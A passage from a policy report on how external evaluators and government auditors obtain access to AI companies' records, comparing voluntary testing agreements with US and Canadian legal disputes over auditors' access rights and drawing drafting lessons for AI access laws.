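- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish their results
- protection from coercion and retaliation
- colleagues at each company with different specialities and points of view

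Several of these conditions would fix the problems with the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator with an internal assessor's access would not have to wait for staff to choose 285 transcripts. If the evaluator had already been working at the company in May, the company could not easily have limited the inquiry to July. An evaluator with access to the board can also appeal to it when a manager refuses a request. This is weak enforcement, but the company can grant this access without a new law.

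Protection from retaliation is harder to secure. A company can promise not to punish an evaluator for a critical report and then not renew the arrangement. A fixed-term contract would help, especially if the company could end it early only for a few stated reasons. The evaluator would still know when the term ended, so some pressure would remain. Having several evaluators from different organisations could reduce the pressure on each, because if the company dropped one, the others could object.

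The Forum's members have an interest in the outcome. Two of them, METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, would be obvious candidates for the work. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the institute. The conditions would still protect any evaluator a company chose. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea of embedded evaluators.

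The White House then obtained a separate promise about auditors from six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX), which signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

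It originally had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the published list of deadlines does not mention what they may see. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm on 31 December and showing it very little. The Forum's conditions are a better guide than the hiring date to whether such an audit will be useful.

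### Government testing agreements

The US government also gets its access by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

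The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, with experts from other parts of government. This gives the centre an advantage over private evaluators, who usually cannot see the secret intelligence they would need to work out which weapons-related questions to ask.

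But a company can leave at any time. The Next Web reported that the agreements are voluntary commitments, not contracts, and that the centre cannot subpoena records or block a release. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House finalised a wider voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it.

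The centre also depends on the White House. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director and removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. The government has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

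In October, the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science and cyber security advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The website's White House source said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the account, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that this prompted questions from Congress in August.

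Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders have little way to test this fear, because they can no longer compare the centre's published findings from before and after the change. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

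Unlike GAO, the centre has no statutory right of access, and its head does not have a long fixed term. It needs the companies' consent to see a model and, in practice, the administration's consent to tell anyone what it found. If a statute gave the centre a right to test models, it would no longer need the companies' consent, but it would still need the administration's.

### Why evaluators still want agreements

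One reason to arrange access by agreement is speed. The three visits to OpenAI were finished within 18 days of the agreement, whereas GAO's statute gives an agency 20 days just to explain what it is withholding. Speed matters after an incident because staff may soon forget the details.

Companies may also share more with evaluators they trust. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted to a closed group. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator that reliably keeps secrets on one project can more easily ask for more access on the next. A legal right to access cannot create that trust by itself, though it could require similar precautions from anyone who uses it.

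Cooperation can also give evaluators help that would be difficult to write into a court order. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limits on its model, which let them analyse far more material in the time they had. One of its researchers helped them check about 18.8 million other entries in the message board's storage area for hidden communication. A company complying with a court order might hand over the same files without explaining how to read them.

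Companies benefit from cooperating too. In one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor. A company has more reason to discuss such a mistake openly with an invited reviewer than with an investigator who can fine it.

But these benefits are available only while the company wants to cooperate, and it has the least reason to cooperate when the evidence is most damaging. OpenAI's willingness to widen the investigation is encouraging, but it had an incentive. The drafts listed gaps in the data, and the final report would probably have listed them too without a fuller dataset.

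The prospect of a law may be another incentive. The Next Web suggests that companies accepted government testing partly to show cooperation before Congress could make it compulsory, and adds that the administration's preference for light regulation weakens the threat. If that is right, voluntary access depends partly on the possibility of legal rights, because a company will probably offer an evaluator more if it expects that refusing would lead to a legally binding demand.

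## How US congressional auditors demand records and sue for them

GAO makes its legally binding demands under section 716 of title 31 of the US Code. Agencies have been required to give GAO information since 1921, but Congress did not let GAO sue for it until 1980. GAO first used that power in 2002, when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney. GAO lost, but the judge did not decide whether it was entitled to the records.

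### From a request to a lawsuit

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* now requires every agency to give the Comptroller General information about its "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions". The Comptroller General may inspect the agency's records to get this information. GAO usually starts by phoning a contact at the agency, with no fixed deadline at this stage. It can escalate if the agency does not produce a record "within a reasonable time".

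The Government Accountability Office (GAO) escalates a records dispute by sending a demand letter to the agency head, who has 20 days to reply. If GAO still hasn't seen the record by then, its head, the Comptroller General, may file a report with the President, Congress, the Attorney General, the agency head and the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). After filing the report, GAO must wait another 20 days before it can sue.

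During that second wait, the President or the OMB Director can block the suit by sending GAO and Congress a certificate. It must state that the Freedom of Information Act would let the agency withhold the record as internal deliberation or law enforcement material, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". It must also explain the reasons in full. Neither official may delegate the decision, and Section 716 provides no way for GAO to contest the certificate. GAO also cannot sue over foreign intelligence records or records that another statute specifically exempts.

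If nothing blocks the suit, GAO can sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The Comptroller General chooses the lawyer. This matters because most federal agencies rely on the Justice Department to sue for them, and here the Justice Department may be defending the agency head. The judge can order the agency head to produce the record and punish disobedience as contempt of court.

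The table compares the dates in the Cheney dispute with those for a hypothetical agency that receives a demand letter on 1 June 2027 and never hands over the record. The wait before a suit runs in calendar days because, according to a note to the statute, the word "calendar" was removed only as surplus. The table counts the reply period the same way and assumes that Cheney's office received the letter on the day GAO sent it.

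| Step | Fastest case | Cheney dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Demand letter arrives | 1 June | 18 July 2001 |
| Last day to reply | 21 June | 7 August 2001 |
| GAO files its report | 22 June | 17 August 2001 |
| Last day to certify | 12 July | 6 September 2001 |
| GAO sues | 13 July | 22 February 2002 |

GAO can therefore sue no sooner than 42 days after the letter arrives. It took 219 days to sue Cheney, and the court ruled 290 days later. An AI company's logs may not last that long, so an evaluator would need a way to ask a judge for an emergency order preserving the evidence.

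Most disputes under section 716 end before GAO sues. In November 2000, GAO sent demand letters to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council for records on how the government approved UN peacekeeping operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, updated in 2004, the State Department rejected the demand but negotiated "reasonable access", the Defense Department settled after GAO filed its report, and the National Security Council refused. The OMB Director then certified that disclosure would harm the government, so GAO could no longer sue. The Congressional Research Service presumes that fear of a lawsuit had encouraged agencies to compromise.

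### Subpoenas to companies

GAO can also subpoena records from people and companies outside the federal government, without first going through the two 20-day periods. If a company refuses, GAO can sue in a district where the company is based or does business, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO can subpoena only records to which it already has access "by law or by agreement". It could not subpoena an AI company's logs simply because it considered an incident dangerous. It would need another statute that covered the logs, or an agreement by the company to give access. An AI law that gave an institute subpoena power in the same words would therefore need a separate clause saying which records the institute may see.

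### The energy task force

In January 2001, President George W. Bush set up a task force under Cheney to recommend a national energy policy. In April, Representatives John Dingell and Henry Waxman, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked GAO to investigate the task force. They understood that it had met privately with selected outsiders, including political donors, and wanted to know who had attended.

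GAO first called on 7 May. Over the next ten weeks, Cheney's lawyers mostly disputed its authority to ask, but they handed over 77 pages about costs, which GAO found "virtually impossible to analyze". On 17 July, the White House told GAO to expect no more documents, and the Comptroller General, David Walker, sent the demand letter the next day.

Walker asked who had attended the task force's nine meetings, who worked for it, whom Cheney and the staff had met, how they chose the people they invited, and how much the work cost. He also asked for minutes and for the information that outsiders had presented, but dropped those two requests at the end of July. In its statutory report to the Vice President, GAO (2001) stressed that it was requesting facts such as names and dates, not communications with the President. The Secretaries of Energy and the Interior and the head of the Environmental Protection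 Agency, who were also members of the task force, had already given GAO the same kind of facts about their own meetings.

Cheney wrote to both houses of Congress that Walker had exceeded his lawful authority, and did not send GAO the list of withheld records that section 716 calls for. GAO filed its report on 17 August, and neither the President nor the OMB Director certified the records. On 6 September, the last day to do so, Cheney's lawyer gave GAO the names of six staff members. GAO received nothing else of significance. GAO paused the dispute after the 11 September attacks and sued in February, after four senators urged it to continue the investigation.

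### What the two sides argued

The parties disagreed first about whether GAO could investigate the task force at all. A 1921 statute requires GAO to investigate everything connected with the government's use of public money. Walker argued that the statute covered the task force because it had used public money, if only on phone calls and salaries. Cheney replied that this reading would let GAO investigate anything a President did, and that the statute meant something closer to auditing accounts.

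A second statute lets GAO evaluate the "results" of any program or activity the government carries out "under existing law". Cheney argued that the task force did not count because the President had created it under the Constitution, not a statute, and that Walker was asking about the process behind the policy, not its results. GAO answered that the Constitution is law too, and that it had reviewed agencies' processes for years without any administration objecting. In an earlier paper, also called *Walker v. Cheney* (May 2002), the Congressional Research Service found both readings of "existing law" tenable, but thought GAO's past reviews of similar White House groups might count in its favour.

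Cheney also denied that he was an "agency" under section 716. GAO pointed out that it wanted the records from him as chair of the task force, and that the statute defines "agency" to include any "instrumentality" of the government.

Finally, Cheney argued that the Constitution lets the President seek advice from department heads and recommend laws to Congress. Since Congress could not regulate how the President did either, he said, it could not investigate the matter or send GAO to do so. He also argued that only the executive branch may go to court to enforce the law. Walker answered that the President could have certified the records or claimed executive privilege, and had done neither.

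An AI company's lawyers could make similar arguments about wording. If a statute entitles an evaluator to "evaluation results", the company might hand over a table of scores and withhold the transcripts and abandoned drafts, arguing that they are part of the process. Naming transcripts and drafts in the statute can prevent this dispute.

### Why the judge dismissed the case

On 9 December 2002, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, *Walker v. Cheney*, without ruling on any of these arguments. He found that Walker lacked standing. To have standing in a US federal court, a party must have suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

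Bates relied mainly on *Raines v. Byrd*, a 1997 Supreme Court case in which six members of Congress had challenged a law that let the President cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because the law had taken nothing from them personally. It had only reduced the power of Congress as a whole, and that loss was too abstract. Bates applied this to Walker in four steps:

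1. Walker had no personal stake in the records. If he retired, the claim would pass to his successor.
2. His office had no separate injury either, because the Comptroller General works for Congress and wanted the records in order to help it.
3. Congress's own injury was too vague. No committee had requested or subpoenaed the records, and Congress had not approved this particular suit. It had given GAO only a "highly generalized" power to sue, 22 years earlier.
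4. History offered little support, since no court had ever ordered the executive branch to give a document to Congress or its agents.

He examined standing especially strictly because deciding the case would have meant ruling on a constitutional conflict between Congress and the executive branch.

### Does the reasoning hold up?

The second and third steps are hard to reconcile. Bates treated the injury as belonging to Congress because Walker was its agent, but then held it against Walker that Congress had not acted itself. Congress had created GAO so that it would not have to demand every record itself. If GAO needs a committee subpoena before it can sue, a congressional majority friendly to the President can prevent the lawsuit by not issuing one.

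GAO (2003) argued that *Raines* was the wrong precedent because the legislators in that case wanted to overturn a statute, while Walker wanted to carry one out. But Bates noted that Congress had also given the *Raines* legislators a statutory right to sue, and they still lost. He conceded that the harm in Walker's case might be more concrete, because Walker had asked for a definite set of records under a statute that entitled him to agency records, while the legislators had no right to receive anything in particular.

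GAO also accused Bates of a factual error. He had noted that the four senators who urged Walker to continue the investigation did not sign as committee chairmen or use committee letterhead. GAO said the senators had been acting for their committees and subcommittees, and that a letter in January 2003 had confirmed this. The dispute suggests that an evaluator working for a legislature would be safer getting a formal committee vote before suing.

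*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, by the House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff on Waxman's side of the dispute, also criticized the ruling, arguing that if an "institutional interest" is not enough to sue on, the Attorney General could not enforce criminal law. This is a good objection to the first step of Bates's reasoning, since any official's claim passes to a successor. It is weaker against the whole ruling, because the Attorney General sues on behalf of the United States, which has its own interest in seeing people obey its laws. The staff also complained that Bates had ignored *Bowsher v. Merck*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about GAO's access to a drug company's records. But that case involved a private company, so it did not raise the conflict between branches that worried Bates.

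Bates's reading of history has more support. Point of Order's *Legislative Privilege and Congressional Standing* (2008), a legal commentary, agreed that there was no precedent for the Comptroller General's attempt to enforce a demand, but found that the House's power to enforce its own subpoenas had a long history. Bates did not decide whether Congress could have sued over a subpoena for the task force's records.

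GAO announced on 7 February 2003 that it would not appeal. It said an appeal would take several years and considerable resources, while private groups were already suing for much of the same information. It also argued that the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of the case and left agencies' duty to provide information intact. But the Congressional Research Service warned that nothing in the opinion clearly limited the ruling to suits against the President or Vice President, and that a broad reading could leave section 716 with no force against agencies.

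GAO seems to have kept its leverage for a while after the Cheney case. *Senators, Obama administration at odds over hiring records* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that, according to GAO official Robert Cramer, GAO had since then always settled with agencies or found another way to do the work. This is GAO's own account, and it doesn't include how much GAO gave up in the settlements.

### What the ruling means for AI evaluators

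The ruling is less of a threat to an evaluator suing an AI company than it was to GAO. The Congressional Research Service saw little reason to think the ruling would weaken GAO's access to private companies' records, since the court applied its strict test because the dispute was between branches of government.

A private evaluator might find it easier than a congressional auditor to sue for records. Bates acknowledged that the Supreme Court had let private parties sue when they were denied information that a statute required to be disclosed. He distinguished those cases because private parties have only a personal interest, not an official one. GAO called it "highly questionable" that private citizens should have more power than the Comptroller General to enforce a right to information, but a nonprofit could benefit from the distinction. The nonprofit would need a statute that entitled it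 to the records, and it would still have to show harm, for example that the refusal had stopped an evaluation it was carrying out.

The evaluator would be in a much weaker position if it worked for Congress and a government department held the records. Suppose the Defense Department runs an AI agent on its own computers, the agent misbehaves, and the department refuses to give the logs to an AI auditor sent by Congress. The auditor would then have the same problem as Walker.

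Walker at least had a written right to sue. If an AI statute states that a company "shall provide" its logs but doesn't mention lawsuits, the evaluator must first persuade a judge that the legislature meant to allow them, which US courts are reluctant to assume. The evaluator must then argue that it has standing. It might therefore have a clear right to the logs but no way to enforce it in court.

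### The directory of new hires

The next major dispute was over whether GAO had a right to the records at all. In 1996, Congress created the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people's jobs and earnings, to help enforce child support orders. GAO wanted to compare it with lists of people receiving benefits from two disability programs, to find any who were working when the rules did not allow it. The programs paid $153 billion to about 15 million people in 2010.

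The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the database, refused. The 1996 law prohibited any use or disclosure "except as expressly provided", and it did not list GAO as a permitted user. The department also told states not to give GAO their copies of the data. Republican Senator Susan Collins called the argument absurd because it would force Congress to mention GAO in every law it passed. Thomas Barker, a former general counsel of the department, thought it probably had the better legal case.

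The Justice Department agreed with the Department of Health and Human Services in August 2011. The Office of Legal Counsel's *GAO Access to National Directory of New Hires* (2011) applied the established rule that a specific statute prevails over a general one. The 1996 law prevailed because it covered this database in particular, while Section 716 covered agency records in general. The office also cited other confidentiality laws in which Congress had expressly protected GAO's access, as evidence that Congress knew how to do so.

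Section 716 bars GAO from suing for a record when another statute "specifically" exempts that record from disclosure to the Comptroller General. The 1996 law never mentioned GAO, so it did not bar a suit, and GAO replied that the law therefore could not have taken away its right to see the records either. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that the rules about when GAO may sue did not determine what GAO was entitled to see.

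The executive branch had now disputed both GAO's right to records and its ability to enforce that right in court. Cheney won because Walker could not enforce a right to the records in court, so the court did not rule on whether GAO had one. In the New Hires dispute, the Justice Department said GAO had no right to the records even if the statute allowed a suit. An AI access law has to deal with both objections. It should give the evaluator a right to sue, and either state that the right of access prevails over older confidentiality laws or list the ones that still apply.

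### Congress's reply in 2017

Congress took more than five years to resolve the matter, even though hardly any members opposed GAO. The House passed a bill 403 to 0 in 2016, but an anonymous senator blocked it. The Senate passed a new version 99 to 0 in January 2017, according to the Congressional Record's *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017), and it became law on 31 January.

The U.S. Congress' *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017) prevents any provision of the Social Security Act, including the restriction on the New Hires data, from limiting GAO's access under section 716. But the 2017 Act leaves GAO's access under other statutes unchanged, so an agency that relies on a different confidentiality law can still argue that the more specific law prevails over section 716.

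The Act also responds to *Walker v. Cheney*. It authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records that GAO needs for its work, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to recognise the "continuing force and effect" of this authorisation until Congress repeals it. This requirement addresses Bates's objection that a general power from 1980 did not show what the Congress of 2002 wanted, and it makes it harder for a judge to dismiss the authorisation because it is old.

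Senator Ben Sasse, who introduced the Senate version, told his colleagues that the bill "clarifies that GAO does have standing in court". He may have been too optimistic, because the Constitution requires a concrete injury and Congress cannot remove that requirement by statute. The Act resolves the authorisation part of Bates's third step, but not his objections that GAO has no injury separate from Congress's and that a general interest in oversight is too vague. The Act also doesn't state that a refusal injures GAO itself, although a judge might have disregarded such a statement.

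No court appears to have tested the authorisation. Agencies are still willing to take the risk. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) reported that two of six agencies had challenged GAO's authority to review data access by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

Legislators writing AI laws could easily copy the 2017 wording. It should work better against a company than against a government department, because a company could not object on separation-of-powers grounds. The wording would also mean that the evaluator would not first have to argue that the legislature meant to let it sue.

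### Canada's Petrofina case

In the 1980s, Canada's Auditor General also lost an access dispute with the government, but for a different reason. In February 1981, the state-owned oil company Petro-Canada announced that it would buy a private competitor, Petrofina Canada. Parliament authorised up to $1.7 billion for the purchase, and a Petro-Canada subsidiary offered $120 a share, according to the Federal Court of Canada's trial judgment. The Auditor General wanted to know how the buyers had valued the shares, and asked for Petro-Canada's records and for Cabinet documents.

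The trial court ruled that Canada's Auditor General was entitled to the records he sought. The government appealed, and a majority of the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in *Canada (Auditor General) v. Canada (Minister of Energy, Mines and Resources)* (1987). The Supreme Court of Canada heard the case in October 1988 and dismissed the Auditor General's appeal in 1989, ordering him to pay costs. It left the remedy to Parliament. An Auditor General who cannot get information may report that to the House of Commons, whose members decide how to respond.

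This solution respects that the Auditor General works for Parliament, and it keeps judges out of a political dispute. Its weakness is that the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so most of the members who would have to force ministers to hand over the documents belong to the ministers' own party.

The ruling should worry an AI evaluator whose statute lets it report a refusal but doesn't mention lawsuits. Suppose the law requires an institute to "inform Parliament" when a company withholds logs. The drafters may have meant this as extra pressure, but the company could argue that reporting is the only remedy the legislature intended. If a court agreed, the institute would have to rely on Parliament to summon the company or pass a new law. The drafters could avoid this by adding that the institute may also ask a court to order the company to hand over the logs.

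## How exceptions narrowed a right to "all records"

On paper, inspectors general have a broader access right than GAO. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitled each inspector general to "all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other material" that their agency held about its programs. But in 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that "all records" did not cover some records that the department's inspector general wanted. An AI law that entitled an institute to "all logs" could be narrowed in the same way.

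An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency head, who usually cannot stop an audit. When Congress extended the Act to the Justice Department in 1988, it allowed the Attorney General to halt an audit or investigation to protect certain sensitive information, such as details of undercover operations. The Attorney General must give the inspector general written reasons, which then go to Congress.

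### The FBI's refusals

Before 2010 the department never questioned its inspector general's legal right to records, according to Michael Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, his Senate testimony while he held the post. The office had even reviewed the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Then, in 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers argued that it should not have three kinds of record:

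- grand jury material, meaning evidence put before the jurors who decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges
- the contents of wiretapped communications
- consumer credit information that the FBI obtains in counterintelligence and terrorism cases

A separate law restricts the disclosure of each. Officials who break these laws can be disciplined or, in some cases, prosecuted, so the FBI's lawyers had some reason for caution. But they also identified about ten other categories that the inspector general might not be entitled to see, including patients' medical records and anything subject to a non-disclosure agreement. The last category is alarming because an agency could create new exceptions by signing contracts, and AI companies routinely sign such agreements.

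The FBI also wanted to check records for relevance before handing them over. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which represents the federal inspectors general, objected to this in a 2011 letter attached to its later protest to Congress (CIGIE, 2015). In the letter, it also said that federal prosecutors had already approved access to some of the disputed grand jury material.

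Horowitz's office got the records it needed in every review he listed, but sometimes only after months. The delays affected two investigations into retaliation against FBI whistleblowers and a review of what agencies had shared before the Boston Marathon bombing. The Attorney General or the deputy had to approve access to the three disputed kinds of record, and could do so only after finding that the review would help them manage the department. This applied even to reviews that might embarrass them.

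### The opinion of July 2015

The Deputy Attorney General put the question to the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. The office answered 14 months later, in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015).

The office began by reading the three secrecy laws fairly generously. Each allows some disclosures for law enforcement or counterintelligence, and the office decided that these included disclosures that help the department's leaders supervise such work. Most of the inspector general's reviews qualified, but routine financial audits and reviews that mainly concerned civil cases did not.

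For those reviews, the office had to decide whether the right to "all records" prevailed over the secrecy laws. It applied two rules. The first was that Congress must say clearly if it wants to override a law protecting highly sensitive private information. The second was that a specific law prevails over a general one. The office used the second rule to deny GAO the New Hires data, as it had in 1988 to deny GAO trade secrets held by the Food and Drug Administration.

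The office considered the word "all" too unclear because the 1978 Act did not mention wiretaps or grand juries and had no phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law".

The inspector general pointed to a different part of the Act, which makes requests to other agencies subject to "any existing statutory restriction". Congress had put no such limit on requests to an inspector general's own agency. The office called this argument plausible, but said it relied on an inference rather than a clear statement.

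The FBI argued that some refusals must be reasonable, citing a clause requiring inspectors general to report information that an agency "unreasonably refused". CIGIE replied that "unreasonably" only lets an inspector general choose which refusals are worth reporting. The office found the clause unclear, and under its first rule any lack of clarity counted against access.

Its best evidence was a 1978 Senate report, which described the access right as broad but "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes". That wording suggests Congress had not meant to override every secrecy law.

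Congress had already tried to settle the matter in December 2014. It barred the department from spending money to deny the inspector general access to records, except under "an express limitation of section 6(a)", the part of the Act that contains the access right. The office considered three readings of that phrase and found two plausible. Under one of these, the secrecy laws counted as express limitations, so the department could keep withholding the records.

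The opinion is careful, and its conclusion follows if one accepts the requirement of a clear statement, but that requirement is more doubtful. Many of the precedents concerned outsiders, such as state attorneys general and the National Archives, whereas the inspector general is part of the department and must still follow the same secrecy laws when publishing. The opinion also let the department withhold records under those laws without the written reasons that the Attorney General must give when halting an audit.

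### The inspectors general object

In August 2015, CIGIE protested on behalf of 72 inspectors general. Their strongest objection was that the department would now decide whether its own inspector general could see a record. Von Spakovsky and Seibler agreed in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and argued that officials could use the opinion to evade investigation. This overstates what the opinion allowed, since most reviews still qualified for the records, but officials did decide which reviews qualified.

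The inspectors general also feared that other agencies would copy the argument. Preliminary research had found more than 1,000 federal laws that restrict disclosure. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already abandoned an audit because the department's lawyers thought handing over the records might break another law. Horowitz also worried that employees might say less as witnesses if they did not know what they could lawfully disclose.

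Congress then passed a differently worded spending restriction. Nine months after its first opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws for the rest of that fiscal year. The policy arguments for secrecy had not changed, but Congress's new wording was clear enough.

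### What the 2016 Act changed

Congress made the solution permanent in December with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. Inspectors general now have access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions the inspector general and expressly limits that access. In 2015, the wiretap law had prevailed because the access law didn't mention wiretaps. Under the new override clause, a secrecy law that doesn't mention inspectors general no longer limits their access.

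Requests for grand jury material follow a separate procedure. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide on a request and must grant it unless access would likely cause one of five listed harms, such as exposing a confidential source. After a denial, the Attorney General has 30 days to explain it to Congress. The Justice Department's inspector general is exempt from this procedure, which would otherwise have let the Attorney General decide requests for the department's own files.

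The Act also requires inspectors general to describe in their regular reports any incident in which an agency restricted or significantly delayed access, along with the agency's justification.

But the same Act strengthened some exceptions. The heads of the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments could already stop an audit to protect sensitive information. The Act also let them block access to the information while the audit continued, which is likely to attract less attention than stopping it. It gave the Secretary of Energy a new power to withhold intelligence and protected nuclear information on national security grounds. The Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general must then send Congress a statement.

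Enforcement stayed weak. Under the U.S. Code's current *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an inspector general who meets an unreasonable refusal must report it to the head of the agency, who may have ordered the refusal. Inspectors general can subpoena companies but must use other methods to get information from federal agencies.

Congress also left out wording the inspectors general had asked for, which would have given access to whatever an inspector general "deems necessary". The Act kept the old condition that records must "relate to" the agency's programs, and it does not specify who decides whether they do.

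### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

That omission mattered at the Department of Homeland Security. On 2 March 2026 its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work, according to a letter to him from Senators Welch and Blumenthal (2026). Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) reports that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases.

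The DHS Office of Inspector General told Congress that the department's top lawyer, James Percival, had demanded further justification for its requests before the department would release the records. In a letter of 30 January, Percival set out "six distinct variables" for judging the requests. None of the six came from the Act. The office warned that the department's approach could compromise an investigation, because more people would learn what investigators were looking for. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, denied any obstruction, and The Hill reported that the office responded by restating its right to all records.

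An override clause does little against this kind of refusal, because the department doesn't need to cite a secrecy law if it can keep asking why the inspector general wants the records. An AI company could do the same to an institute by asking it to prove that each log is relevant before anyone there has read it.

Senator Duckworth (2026) wrote to Noem that the department had repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office of one exception, the Secretary's power to stop its investigations, which no Secretary had ever used. The department had also demanded a list of every open inquiry, including criminal ones. A Secretary must give written reasons only after using the power, so a reminder can pressure the office without creating that duty.

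Inspectors general are also vulnerable in ways that no access clause can fix. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings across inspector general offices.

Baltimore's inspector general, Isabel Mercedes Cumming, has had more success by suing the city over access to its records. Her office reported that a senior employee had told the city's technology staff to block its access to the employee's emails and other documents (Reutter, *Baltimore inspector general responds to criticism and taunts by mayor's office*, 2026). The employee was under investigation at the time (CBS News, *Senior Baltimore employee under investigation sought to cut inspector general access*, 2026). Later in September, a judge rejected the city's emergency request to block her access, and the city had to comply with her subpoenas and restore her electronic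 access immediately (CBS News, *Judge rejects Baltimore's emergency request to block inspector general's access to records*, 2026).

The mayor had accused Cumming of snooping on employees' communications, but she denied that her office monitored emails live. Staff at an AI company might have the same worry about an embedded evaluator with standing access to their messages. Logging every file the evaluator opens would let someone check for snooping without blocking access.

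### Four kinds of written exception

Some exceptions apply by subject, such as the bar on GAO lawsuits over foreign intelligence records. That bar is justified because a leak could expose informants. The AI records most at risk from a subject exception are classified evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The closest existing parallel is the Energy Secretary's power over nuclear information. If an exception covered the whole evaluation, an institute might not even learn whether the model had passed. A narrower exception would protect the test questions and answers but give the institute an unclassified result, and let any of its staff with security clearance read the rest.

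Some exceptions protect a particular institution or function. Under section 714 of title 31, GAO may audit the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but not its deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy. This makes it harder for politicians to pressure the people who set interest rates. A legislator might similarly exempt an AI company's deliberations about releasing a model, so that staff can debate safety frankly. The institute would then lose access to the messages and drafts in which employees had warned against the release. The company could also withhold test results by sending them through its release committee and calling them part of the deliberations. To prevent this, the law could protect opinions and advice but not data or test results.

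Some exceptions let an official block access to records by signing a certificate. The President or the White House budget director, for example, can use one to block a GAO lawsuit. In AI, the records most likely to be withheld this way are security details, such as how a company guards its weights and which attacks have worked. Thieves could use those details, so some protection is reasonable. A certificate at least makes a named person responsible for the refusal. But if the company's own security chief could sign it, it would add little to an ordinary refusal by the company. A government official would be a better choice, though not one whose department buys the company's models.

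**Another law's secrecy rule** can limit a right to records. The wiretap and grand jury laws are examples. In AI, this kind of exception is most likely to cover users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they have not agreed to let an evaluator read about them. US law already restricts when some online services may disclose their users' messages, and a company could argue that this covers chats with its models. This kind of exception is the hardest for a drafter to control, because it can come from any older law or from one passed later.

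### How to keep exceptions narrow

An override clause can set aside secrecy rules in other laws, and the 2016 wording is a good model because it also covers later laws that don't mention the evaluator. An AI version should state that private contracts cannot limit access either. The Office of Legal Counsel warned in 2015 that even "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might not always defeat a detailed secrecy law, so the safest course is to name the most important secrecy laws as well. A US state legislature cannot override a federal secrecy law at all.

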